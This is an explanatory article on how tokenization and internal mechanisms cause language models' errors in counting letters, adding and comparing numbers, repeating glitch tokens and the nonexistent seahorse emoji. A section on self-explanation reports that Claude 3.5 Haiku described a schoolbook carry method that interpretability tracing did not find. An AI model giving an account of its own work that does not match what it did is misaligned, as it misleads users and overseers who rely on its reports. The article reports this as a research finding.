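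This is an imperfect test of the explanation, because the model had never received words in this form during training. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter-editing tasks, its score fell from 68.0% to 52.7% when the text arrived letter by letter. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers a likely reason. Models that receive single letters reassemble them into a representation of the whole word and work from that, so they may not use the letters separately. A model trained on letters from the start might do better.

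### What predicts the errors

If the tokenizer causes the errors, they should depend on how it cuts the word. The largest test of this is *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026). Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings from ordinary text, spread evenly over lengths of 4 to 10 characters, and built four kinds of question from them. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first.

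| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a given letter occur? | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48% | 66% |
| At what position does a letter first occur? | 44% | 65% |
| At what position does it last occur? | 32% | 63% |

The strawberry question is an example of the easiest of these tasks, counting a given letter. Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the word, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 means a perfect linear fall in accuracy as the property increases. For counting a given letter, the average correlation was −0.31 with the true number of occurrences, −0.21 with the length of the word, and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. For GPT-4o the figures were −0.34, −0.10 and 0.01, in the same order. Accuracy therefore had little to do with how many tokens the word was split into, and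 more to do with how many times the letter occurred.

However, the number of tokens is a crude measure. When two words are equally long, the one with more tokens hides fewer letters in each, but the model has to add up counts from more tokens, so the two effects could cancel out. Average token length, which measures the hiding more directly, had a correlation of −0.14, still weaker than the correlation with the true count.

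Other studies give tokenization a larger role. In *StringLLM*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models process hash strings, which look like random letters and digits, more accurately than other strings, and linked this to each token covering few characters. Tairan Fu and colleagues (2024) found that letter-counting errors correlate with the number of tokens as well as with word length and repeated letters. Because long words tend to have more tokens, a study has to separate the effects of length and token count. CharBench makes this easier because its word lengths are evenly spread.

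When the task was to find a letter's position, by contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. The correlations were −0.25 for the letter's first occurrence and −0.26 for its last, stronger than for any other property measured. This makes sense if the model works from facts about tokens. To locate the "b" in "str", "aw", "berry", it would need the lengths of the first two tokens and the letter's position in the third, and a longer token has more positions to distinguish. Several of the weaker models were more sensitive to how far into the word the letter came.

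GPT-4o's errors in finding letters are therefore clearly inhuman, because they follow a variable that a human reader would ignore. Errors in counting letters are less clearly inhuman, because a word with four s's may be harder for anyone than a word with one. But models could also do worse on high counts without counting at all. Most of them tended to answer too low, and a model that simply tends to give small numbers will be right when a letter occurs once and wrong when it occurs three times.

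### Counts that don't reach the answer

Small models seem to favor particular numbers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion weights, on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They took the most probable next token as the answer. The right answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing among them would be right 33% of the time. The models without chat training scored close to that, and those with chat training scored about 40%.

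Their wrong answers showed that they were not counting. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost regardless of the word, and the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly over the three numbers. After chat training, most models alternated between "1" and "2". A model that usually answers "1" would score much higher on a test where most letters occur once, which may be why models do better on other tests of the same skill.

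Datta and colleagues then looked for the right count inside the models. For each layer and letter they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a vector from the model, multiplies it by a matrix and picks the count with the highest score. They tested the probe on words it had not been trained on, so it could not succeed by memorizing them. The results depended on where they took the vector:

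- For a single token, the probe read the number of occurrences with over 90% accuracy in the early layers of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights.
- At the last token of a word, which has to combine information from all the word's tokens, accuracy stayed above 80%.
- At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, it was always below 80%.

The probe could recover the right count even when the model gave a wrong one. So these models had learned something close to Boman's table, and much of the addition, but they made little use of this when answering.

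To find out where the count was lost, the researchers applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to vectors from earlier layers. In the last layers, the wrong answer gained probability at the expense of the right one, an effect they call suppression. Qwen's final layer raised the probability of its habitual answer, "1", by about 30%, and Llama's raised that of its favored answer by about 7%. In another experiment, they ran the model on two prompts with different right answers, such as one about "apple" and one about "ada", and copied vectors from one run into the other. When they did this, one part of Qwen's final layer made the right answer less likely. Many parts of the model each contributed a little to carrying the count to the answer.

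"Suppression" may be too strong a word. The researchers measured the probabilities only on prompts that the model had answered wrongly, so the wrong answer was bound to be more probable than the right one by the last layer. They learned how late this happens. A successful probe shows that a researcher can calculate the count from the vector, not that the model had arrived at an answer and then rejected it. The last layers may just add a strong preference for "1" to a weak signal about the letters.

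Models also miscount the items in a plain list, where nothing is hidden inside a token. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models how many items were in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items. Some lists had common words such as "apple" and "table", and others had random strings of consonants and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if splitting items into tokens caused the errors. One Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 92% on random strings and 70% on common words. The random strings are also easier to tell apart, as Ait Hou and colleagues point out, and this may have helped more than the extra tokens hurt. Still, the result shows that heavier splitting doesn't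 always make counting harder.

With common words, the same Qwen model counted every list of 10 items correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, which it usually counted as 12. Llama tended to answer too low, and a third model, OLMo, often gave one of a few mid-range numbers. Probes again recovered the true count from the vectors in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

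To test whether a late part of the network was only blocking a finished answer, Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late component by −0.5. In Qwen, this corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. It had almost no effect on Gemma, which made the same kind of error with odd numbers. Listing the items before giving the total worked far better, bringing all three models tested with it to at least 97% accuracy. This suggests that the models have the information and can count, but have not learned to combine the two in a single forward pass.

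### Counting characters to break lines

Language models can track characters well when predicting text requires it. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

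No token comes with its length attached, and the text does not state the width of the lines. The model works out both in several steps:

1. Each token's vector contains information about how many characters the token has.
2. Attention in the first layers adds these lengths up. It starts from a rough estimate, the number of tokens since the last line break times about four characters, and corrects it when the tokens are longer or shorter than average.
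3. The model obtains the width in a similar way, from the distance between earlier line breaks.
4. Other attention steps compare the two. They respond most strongly when the current count is slightly below the width, and several of them, each tuned to a different distance, together give the number of characters left.
5. The last layers compare that number with the length of the word the model is about to produce.

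When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model put the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. To check that it used the character count, they replaced the part of the vector that represents the count with the average for a different count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also tried inserting "@@", which in records of code changes marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. In ordinary prose, "@@" drew some of the attention that should have gone to the previous line break, and the model became less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs that occur in code.

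The length of a line is the sum of the lengths of its tokens, just as the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. Models can track line length, so they can learn a hidden property of each token and add it up. Training probably explains why they do this better for length than for letters. Tracking length helps a model predict every line break in a wrapped document, and such documents are common enough that even a model with 70 million weights learns the skill. Sentences that state how many r's a word has are rare, and the count helps predict almost nothing else in a text.

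Breaking lines also requires less precision than counting letters. In the early layers, Haiku's estimate of the line length was typically off by about 5 characters, which will often still lead to the right break. A letter count for "strawberry" is wrong if it is off by one. The study therefore shows that models can add across tokens, but not that the same mechanism could give exact letter counts.

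### How models learn to spell

A model can learn spelling because the tokenizer splits related strings in different ways. A word may be one token in the middle of a sentence, three tokens after a bracket, and different tokens when it is mistyped or in capitals. These forms occur in similar contexts, so training gives them related vectors, and the model can learn something about the letters in larger tokens from the smaller ones. It can also learn from text that spells words out, such as a dictionary entry or a program that splits a string. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained probes to detect individual letters in token vectors and attributed their success to the variation in tokenization.

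Learning to spell this way is inefficient because the model has to learn the spelling of each token separately. Rabe and colleagues note that GPT-4's vocabulary contains 11 versions of "apple". The forms of the German word "hoch" (high) involve 19 different tokens, even without counting capitalized forms. Rare tokens give the model the fewest clues to their spelling. According to the LessWrong post, ChatGPT could not reverse "riedenheit", a piece of the German word for satisfaction that is a single token for GPT-4o. When people in the discussion asked ChatGPT to spell it, the result depended on how they phrased the question. Popular examples give the model more clues. One commenter noticed that Claude had improved on "strawberry" but not on similar questions about other words, and suspected that it had learned the answer from the many web pages that discuss it.

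Rabe and colleagues tried giving the model the spelling directly. In their method, the vector for a token *t* is the average of two parts:

*e*(*t*) = ½ [*e*ₜₒₖ(*t*) + *e*ₗₑₜₜₑᵣₛ(*t*)]

The first part is the usual learned vector for the token. The second is the sum of vectors for the token's first 16 bytes (its first 16 characters in plain English text), each rotated by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token. Without the rotation, "tar" and "rat" would get the same sum. Tokens that share letters share part of their vectors, so the model does not have to learn each spelling from scratch.

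The researchers trained two models of about 800 million weights on the same text in the same order, one with this change and one without. Accuracy at counting a given letter rose from 12.6% to 27.4% with the change, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model could spell any words backwards, and both usually wrote them forwards instead. The models were very small by current standards, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a large model could do with the same information. But since both were trained on the same text, the improvement shows that missing information about letters causes some of the errors. The remaining errors show that a model can have the letters in its input and still fail to count them. The change also slightly improved prediction of ordinary text, by about as much as 8% more computing would have.

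A cheaper option is to keep the tokenizer but randomly vary how it splits words during training, so that the model sometimes receives a familiar word in smaller pieces. The leading companies have not disclosed whether they do this.

### Models that read characters or bytes

Developers can also drop the tokenizer and train a model on characters, or on bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and letters in many other scripts take two or more. Such a model has a separate position for each letter in "strawberry", so attention can pick out the r's directly, and the model doesn't have to learn that two different tokens spell the same word.

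Rabe and colleagues report that character-level models can match or beat token-based ones trained on the same data, but need far more computation because the same text takes up many more positions. They also write more slowly. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out that each prediction takes a lot of computation, and a model that writes letter by letter needs ten forward passes for "strawberry", while GPT-4o can write it in one.

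Several designs try to get the benefits of bytes with less computation. Charformer and MegaByte take in characters or bytes but group them inside the model, so that most of the layers work on fewer positions. Newer versions learn during training where each group should begin and end. Rabe and colleagues think these could eventually make tokenizers obsolete, but consider them a risky choice for large training runs because they are complicated. A model that reads bytes would still have to learn to count. The models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested were given every item in the list and still got the total wrong.

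## Comparing and adding numbers split into tokens

A tokenizer can hide the digits of a number just as it hides the letters of a word. Numbers add another difficulty because a digit's value depends on how many digits follow it. The 8 in 83 means eighty, while the 8 in 8302080 means eight million. Under causal attention, the vector for a number's first token cannot reflect the digits in the tokens after it, so the model has to work out place values later.

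GPT-3 left numerals to byte-pair encoding, which happened to give 710 its own token but not 711. Most later tokenizers follow a fixed rule:

| Rule | 8302080 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | Llama 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 |
| Groups of three, starting from the left | 830, 208, 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 |
| Groups of three, starting from the right | 8, 302, 080 | the same GPT models, if the number has commas |

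The direction of grouping matters when a model adds. Take 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

If 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 is split into three-digit tokens from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the tokens in the same position, since 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. If the numbers are split from the left, their first tokens are 830 and 352, which add up to 1182, but the answer's first token is 118. To produce the next token, 315, the model needs the last digit of each number's first token and the first two digits of its second token. These give 020 + 294 = 314, and the 1 carried from 80 + 56 makes 315.

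### Changing only the grouping

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how much the grouping of digits into tokens affects accuracy. They could not change the tokenizer of OpenAI's models directly, so they wrote the numbers with commas, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Their 90 problems used numbers of 7 to 9 digits, and each prompt included eight worked examples. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

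Commas seem to have helped because they group the digits from the right. Their familiarity from ordinary text doesn't explain the benefit, because spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, even though numbers are rarely written like 8#302#080. The extra tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers, don't explain it either. Separators that grouped the digits from the left added just as many tokens, but they did not help and often hurt.

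The errors followed a regular pattern. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 problems, 100 for each possible combination of lengths. When the numbers were written without commas, it got 94% right unless the answer was longer than both numbers, as in the example above. In that case, it got 8.25% right. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong, by amounts that varied widely. The number of carries made no clear difference.

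The fourth digit is the first digit of the answer's second token. In the example, it is the 3 in 315, which depends on the last digits of 830 and 352. Singh and Strouse take the pattern as a sign that the model follows some systematic but flawed procedure, which they did not identify. Misalignment alone does not explain the failure, because a 7-digit number and an 8-digit number are also misaligned when split from the left, and the model usually added them correctly if the answer had 8 digits.

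GPT-3.5 could fix the grouping itself. When the worked examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, especially in a later version, but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, presumably a smaller model.

### Longer sums

Later models still made errors that depend on the grouping. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and to write just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except in a version of Google's Gemini that could run code. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

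- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5679006 instead of 679011.
- In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For 10 + 19, it might give an answer in the thirties.

GPT-5, which made mostly misalignment errors, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. The size of the shift also usually matched the number of digits per token. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seems to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits, usually shifted it by one.

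However, the models that used single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help a model track digit positions, as long as the tokens are all the same length.

Close carry errors look more independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with independent probability *p*, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting all *n* close carries in a sum right. With an error rate of 2% per close carry, it would have a 74% chance of getting 15 of them right in a row. Bie and colleagues found that this formula described some models well, especially Gemma 3, although several were more reliable at the last close carry than it predicts.

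People also forget to carry, particularly in sums this long. But nobody would find 51-digit numbers easier to add than 50-digit ones, so the errors that depend on whether the number of digits is a multiple of three are more clearly inhuman.

### Whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9

Many models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to tokenization. A tokenizer that groups digits often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The first two tokens match, so a model that compares the last tokens as whole numbers will answer that 9.11 is larger.

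Another possible explanation is that the model treats the numbers as something other than decimals. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. September 11 comes after September 9, and version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that the neurons contributing to such errors in Llama 3.1 8B included some that respond to Bible verses and to the September 11 attacks. Switching off the Bible verse neurons made the model more accurate at comparing decimals.

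That intervention did not change the tokens, so the way the numbers are split cannot be the whole cause. It may still contribute, because a single token for "11" makes it easier to read the digits after the point as a whole number. A model with single-digit tokens could help test this. If it compared 9.11 and 9.9 token by token, it would find that 1 is less than 9 and answer correctly, whereas a model that read them as verse numbers would answer incorrectly with either tokenizer.

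Models also have trouble with numbers other than 9.11, and with arithmetic as well as comparison. Bie and colleagues cite a 2025 forum post about a version of GPT-5 that could not solve 5.9 = *x* + 5.11, where *x* is 0.79. The date of the September 11 attacks doesn't help explain that case, though verse and version numbers might.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that models also have difficulty comparing numbers in different notations. Given one worked example, open models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 50% (chance) and 70%. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, regardless of the values. GPT-4.1 scored over 92%, and its errors were most common when the numbers were close together. People would probably find close numbers harder too, so that pattern is not distinctively inhuman.

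### Adding in a single forward pass

People learn at school to add from right to left, because carries move left. A model writes the leftmost digits first, so it has to allow for carries before it has written the digits that cause them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of features, units whose meaning is easier to identify, and followed how the features influence one another. They found two paths that run in parallel:

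1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The two results give 95 only when combined. If the estimate covers 88 to 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

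The model also uses these features when nobody has asked for a sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature has the role they ascribe to it. However, their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation.

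### Many rules or one method

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had described a messier process in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied individual neurons in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest total score, though no single rule yields it.

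About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the answers, and 91% of these fitted a type of rule the researchers could identify. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applies to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The model still solved most of these problems, partly because other rules also favored the right answer.

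The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons together supported the right answer slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues had instead expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules covered.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found more order in the collection. It identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that do much of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

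These neurons represent the sum as positions on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* is at the angle

360° × *n* / *T*

and the model uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Take 18 + 4 = 22. On the circle with period 10, 22 is in the same place as 2, 12 and 32, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 100 distinguishes all the numbers below 100, but 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could confuse them. On the circle with period 2, they are on opposite sides. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for that period, some of the probability moved to the neighbors of the right answer.

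Llama also uses these neurons to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the relevant part of the model's internal vector from the months question into an ordinary addition problem, which the model then tended to answer with 14. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model could compute the right sum, 30, and still give the wrong month.

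The circles fit the two paths in Claude quite well, since those with large periods would give the sum's rough size and the one with period 10 its last digit. They also make the bag of heuristics look less haphazard. A neuron that responds when the sum leaves a certain remainder is a partial rule, but a set of neurons that systematically covers the remainders is closer to a method. It is unclear how far this goes, because Nikankin and colleagues covered all four operations with numbers up to 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues covered mostly sums of numbers up to 100 in a single model.

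The tokenizer may also affect which method a model learns. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating the digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models learn similar periodic representations of numbers. But it also reports that in models trained from scratch on addition alone, the tokenizer determines whether these representations appear.

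### Where carries go wrong

Adding numbers split into several tokens also requires carrying between tokens. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied these carries in Qwen3-4B, a small model with single-digit tokens, using sums of three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model finds each carry by estimating a continuous quantity and, in effect, rounding it down, rather than by computing a whole number directly.

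For 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. The quantity that reaches the hundreds column is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

which rounds down to a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the answer is 651. If the model's estimate is slightly off, the carry is still 1. But if the true value is 1.02, a small error can push the estimate below 1, and the digit comes out one too low.

Error rates did rise sharply near whole numbers. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the errors best. With that much noise, a value of 1.02 leads to an error about 34% of the time, and a value of 1.51 practically never does. This would also explain the close carry errors in the larger models, since a column that adds to 9 or 10 puts the quantity close to 1.

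As with counting letters, the model's vectors often contained more accurate information than its answers. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column sum and the carry from these vectors, and overruled the model when its digit was inconsistent with them. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. A related test showed that the carry was the weak point, since supplying the true carry raised the share to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

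The explanation does not extend to multiplication, at least in small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 problems and found that the rounding formula fitted their errors worse than a constant error rate did. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. That would make sense if the model represents parity separately, as Llama does with period 2. But the Llama and Gemma models in the test showed no such pattern, perhaps because they got most of the problems wrong.

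### A model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two parallel paths as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to add in a forward pass without such guidance. The two skills come from different parts of training, and nothing in training requires Claude's explanations to match how it adds.

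The tracing method misses much of the computation, so the researchers can't rule out that something like a carry also plays a part. Qwen3-4B's vectors do contain information about carries. But Claude's reply describes adding the ones first and then the tens, while the researchers found parallel paths. The reply gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, and a user who saw only the conversation would have no reason to doubt it.

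## Tokens the model never learned and an emoji that does not exist

Models have seen the pieces of "strawberry" and 8302080 many times in training, but a tokenizer's vocabulary also contains tokens that the model has hardly ever seen. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that OpenAI's GPT models were "largely incapable" of repeating some of these glitch tokens, the most famous of which is " SolidGoldMagikarp", and responded in strange ways instead (quoted in *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*).

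A user quoted in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT very reliably said "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", while an older OpenAI model said "disperse". The user could work out from such answers which chat model came from which underlying model.

### How a token goes unlearned

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often use different text for the two steps. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of someone who posted very often in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, and the name was apparently common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token. If developers then leave pages from forums like this out of the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model has almost no chance to learn what it stands for.

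A token can also go unlearned because it is a fragment of a longer one. Byte-pair encoding forms "rastructure" as a step toward "Infrastructure", so both are in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tokenizer nearly always joins "rastructure" to the letters before it, so the fragment presumably reaches the model on its own very rarely. Some tokens never reach the model. *How Tokenizer Choices Shape Hidden Risks in Popular Language Models* reports more than 1,400 untrained emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models and classes them as "unreachable".

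An unlearned token gives the model little information when it appears in the input, but that doesn't fully explain why a model would be unable to write it. Part of the answer may be geometric. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token at the input and at the output, where the token's score is the product *w* · *h* of its vector *w* and the final vector *h*. Suppose the vector of a glitch token lies in the middle of the others, so that it is a weighted average of them:

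*w* = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ *w*ᵢ, where each *λ*ᵢ is positive and they add up to 1

Then its score is

*w* · *h* = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *h*)

which is an average of the other tokens' scores. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so whatever *h* is, some other token scores at least as high. A model that always writes the highest-scoring token would practically never write this one.

The evidence for this explanation is modest. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* found some signs that the odd tokens have such vectors, but its author could not confirm this and noted that some of the tokens do not fit. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* found similar behavior in all four sizes of GPT-2. After a reader found a bug in the code, the author expected that fewer tokens were impossible to produce than the post had suggested, and that more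 were only difficult.

### Testing whole vocabularies

Glitch tokens did not disappear with GPT-3. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite forum posts about them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. Each model had to repeat the token exactly, spell it character by character, and say how many characters it has. A token that failed any of these tests counted as a glitch token. Four of the models illustrate the range:

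| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed any test | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 (11.9%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 (13.8%) | 21,740 (8.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 (17.2%) | 11,733 (9.1%) |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 6,240 (19.5%) | 3,058 (9.6%) |

These counts probably overestimate how many tokens the models never learned. Depending on the model, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the length test, and models miscount the letters of ordinary words too. Tang and colleagues reply that every model passed the length test on at least 80% of its vocabulary, so they attribute the failures to particular tokens. But a model may know a long token and still miscount its letters. The failures also depend on the model's ability. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which has the same vocabulary as the small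 version and learned from much the same text, had 15,878 glitch tokens, over a quarter fewer.

It may be possible to find unlearned tokens without prompting the model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, calculated a score for each token from the matrix that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B uses to choose its output. The scores identified a Chinese phrase about plant encyclopedias that users already knew was a glitch token. One known example is little evidence of how many others the method would miss.

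### Replacing the token with familiar pieces

If a model fails because it never learned a token, encoding the same text in other tokens should help. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the tokenizer's rules for building glitch tokens. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8, but it broke so many other tokens that both models ended up with more failures than before. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure", which Qwen had handled without trouble.

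Their solution, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer and the model alone and swaps the token numbers in between:

1. For each glitch token, the software lists ways to build the same string from tokens that passed all three tests.
2. It estimates how reliable the pieces are, alone and next to each other, and tries up to eight promising combinations in full prompts.
3. It keeps the best combination if this also passes a separate set of checks, and stores it in a table.
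4. When a user's text contains the glitch token, the software looks it up and sends the model the stored pieces instead.

One example is "fortawesome". A model that received this as a single token described a game about building forts. When the user typed "fort awesome", with a space, the model correctly described an icon library. With GlitchPatch, it also gave the relevant answer for the original spelling.

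On average, GlitchPatch fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. The choice of pieces mattered, since splitting the tokens into characters or bytes fixed at most 54% in the three models compared, while GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89%. No previously normal token got worse, because the method is designed to leave those tokens unchanged.

The repair is good evidence about the cause, since the text and the weights stay the same and only the token numbers change. The 85% probably overstates the practical benefit, because the software chose the pieces using reworded versions of the same three tests. On tasks closer to ordinary use, such as answering a question about a name or copying it, average accuracy in five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The table works for only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it whenever they change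 the weights.

### An emoji that many people remember

A glitch token is a piece of the user's text for which the model has learned no meaning. Conversely, a model can represent a meaning that no text can express. There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 many models said there was one and then tried to write it.

Public interest grew after someone posted a conversation with GPT-5 on X on September 6, 2025. The post prompted the creation of a test for other models, SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*. A typical response claimed that the seahorse emoji exists, then produced a tropical fish, a horse or a dolphin. The model then apologized for the mistake and tried again, sometimes many times in a row.

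Many people also believe that a seahorse emoji exists, so the belief is not distinctively inhuman. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* reports that the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that defines emojis, declined a proposal for a seahorse in 2018. A Japanese word processor from 1988 had a seahorse icon, but few of the people who remember the emoji could have used it. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), the AI researcher Theia Vogel suggests that models may have learned the belief from people who hold it, or may have inferred it, as a person could, from the many other sea animals that have emojis.

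A model can also claim that a seahorse emoji exists without getting into a loop. In a poll by the AI company Opper, GPT-5 answered that the emoji exists and that users can find it by searching for "seahorse" on their keyboards. It did not try to write the emoji, so it had no wrong emoji to correct.

### How the loop arises

Vogel's explanation of the loop starts where the model has written something like "Yes, here is the seahorse emoji:" and has to produce the next token.

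1. The layers build a vector that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". The same kind of combination works for emojis that exist, such as "fish" with "emoji".
2. The final layer compares this vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. Nothing matches exactly, so a related emoji gets the highest score.
3. The wrong emoji becomes part of the text. On the next forward pass, the model can read it, and a correction becomes the likely continuation.
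4. The text still says that the emoji exists, so the model tries again.

A toy example shows how the second step goes wrong. Suppose vectors have only three numbers, for how much something has to do with horses, the sea and emojis. The model's vector is (1, 1, 2), with the largest number for "emoji" because the sentence calls for one. The score multiplies matching numbers and adds the results:

| Possible output | Vector | Score |
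|---|---|---|
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 2) | 5 |
| Tropical fish emoji | (0, 1, 2) | 5 |
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 2) | 6 |

Without the last row, the horse and the fish tie, and a small difference between models would decide which one appears. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) observes that different models produced different wrong emojis, which fits this explanation. The model has no separate signal that 5 is a worse match than it needed.

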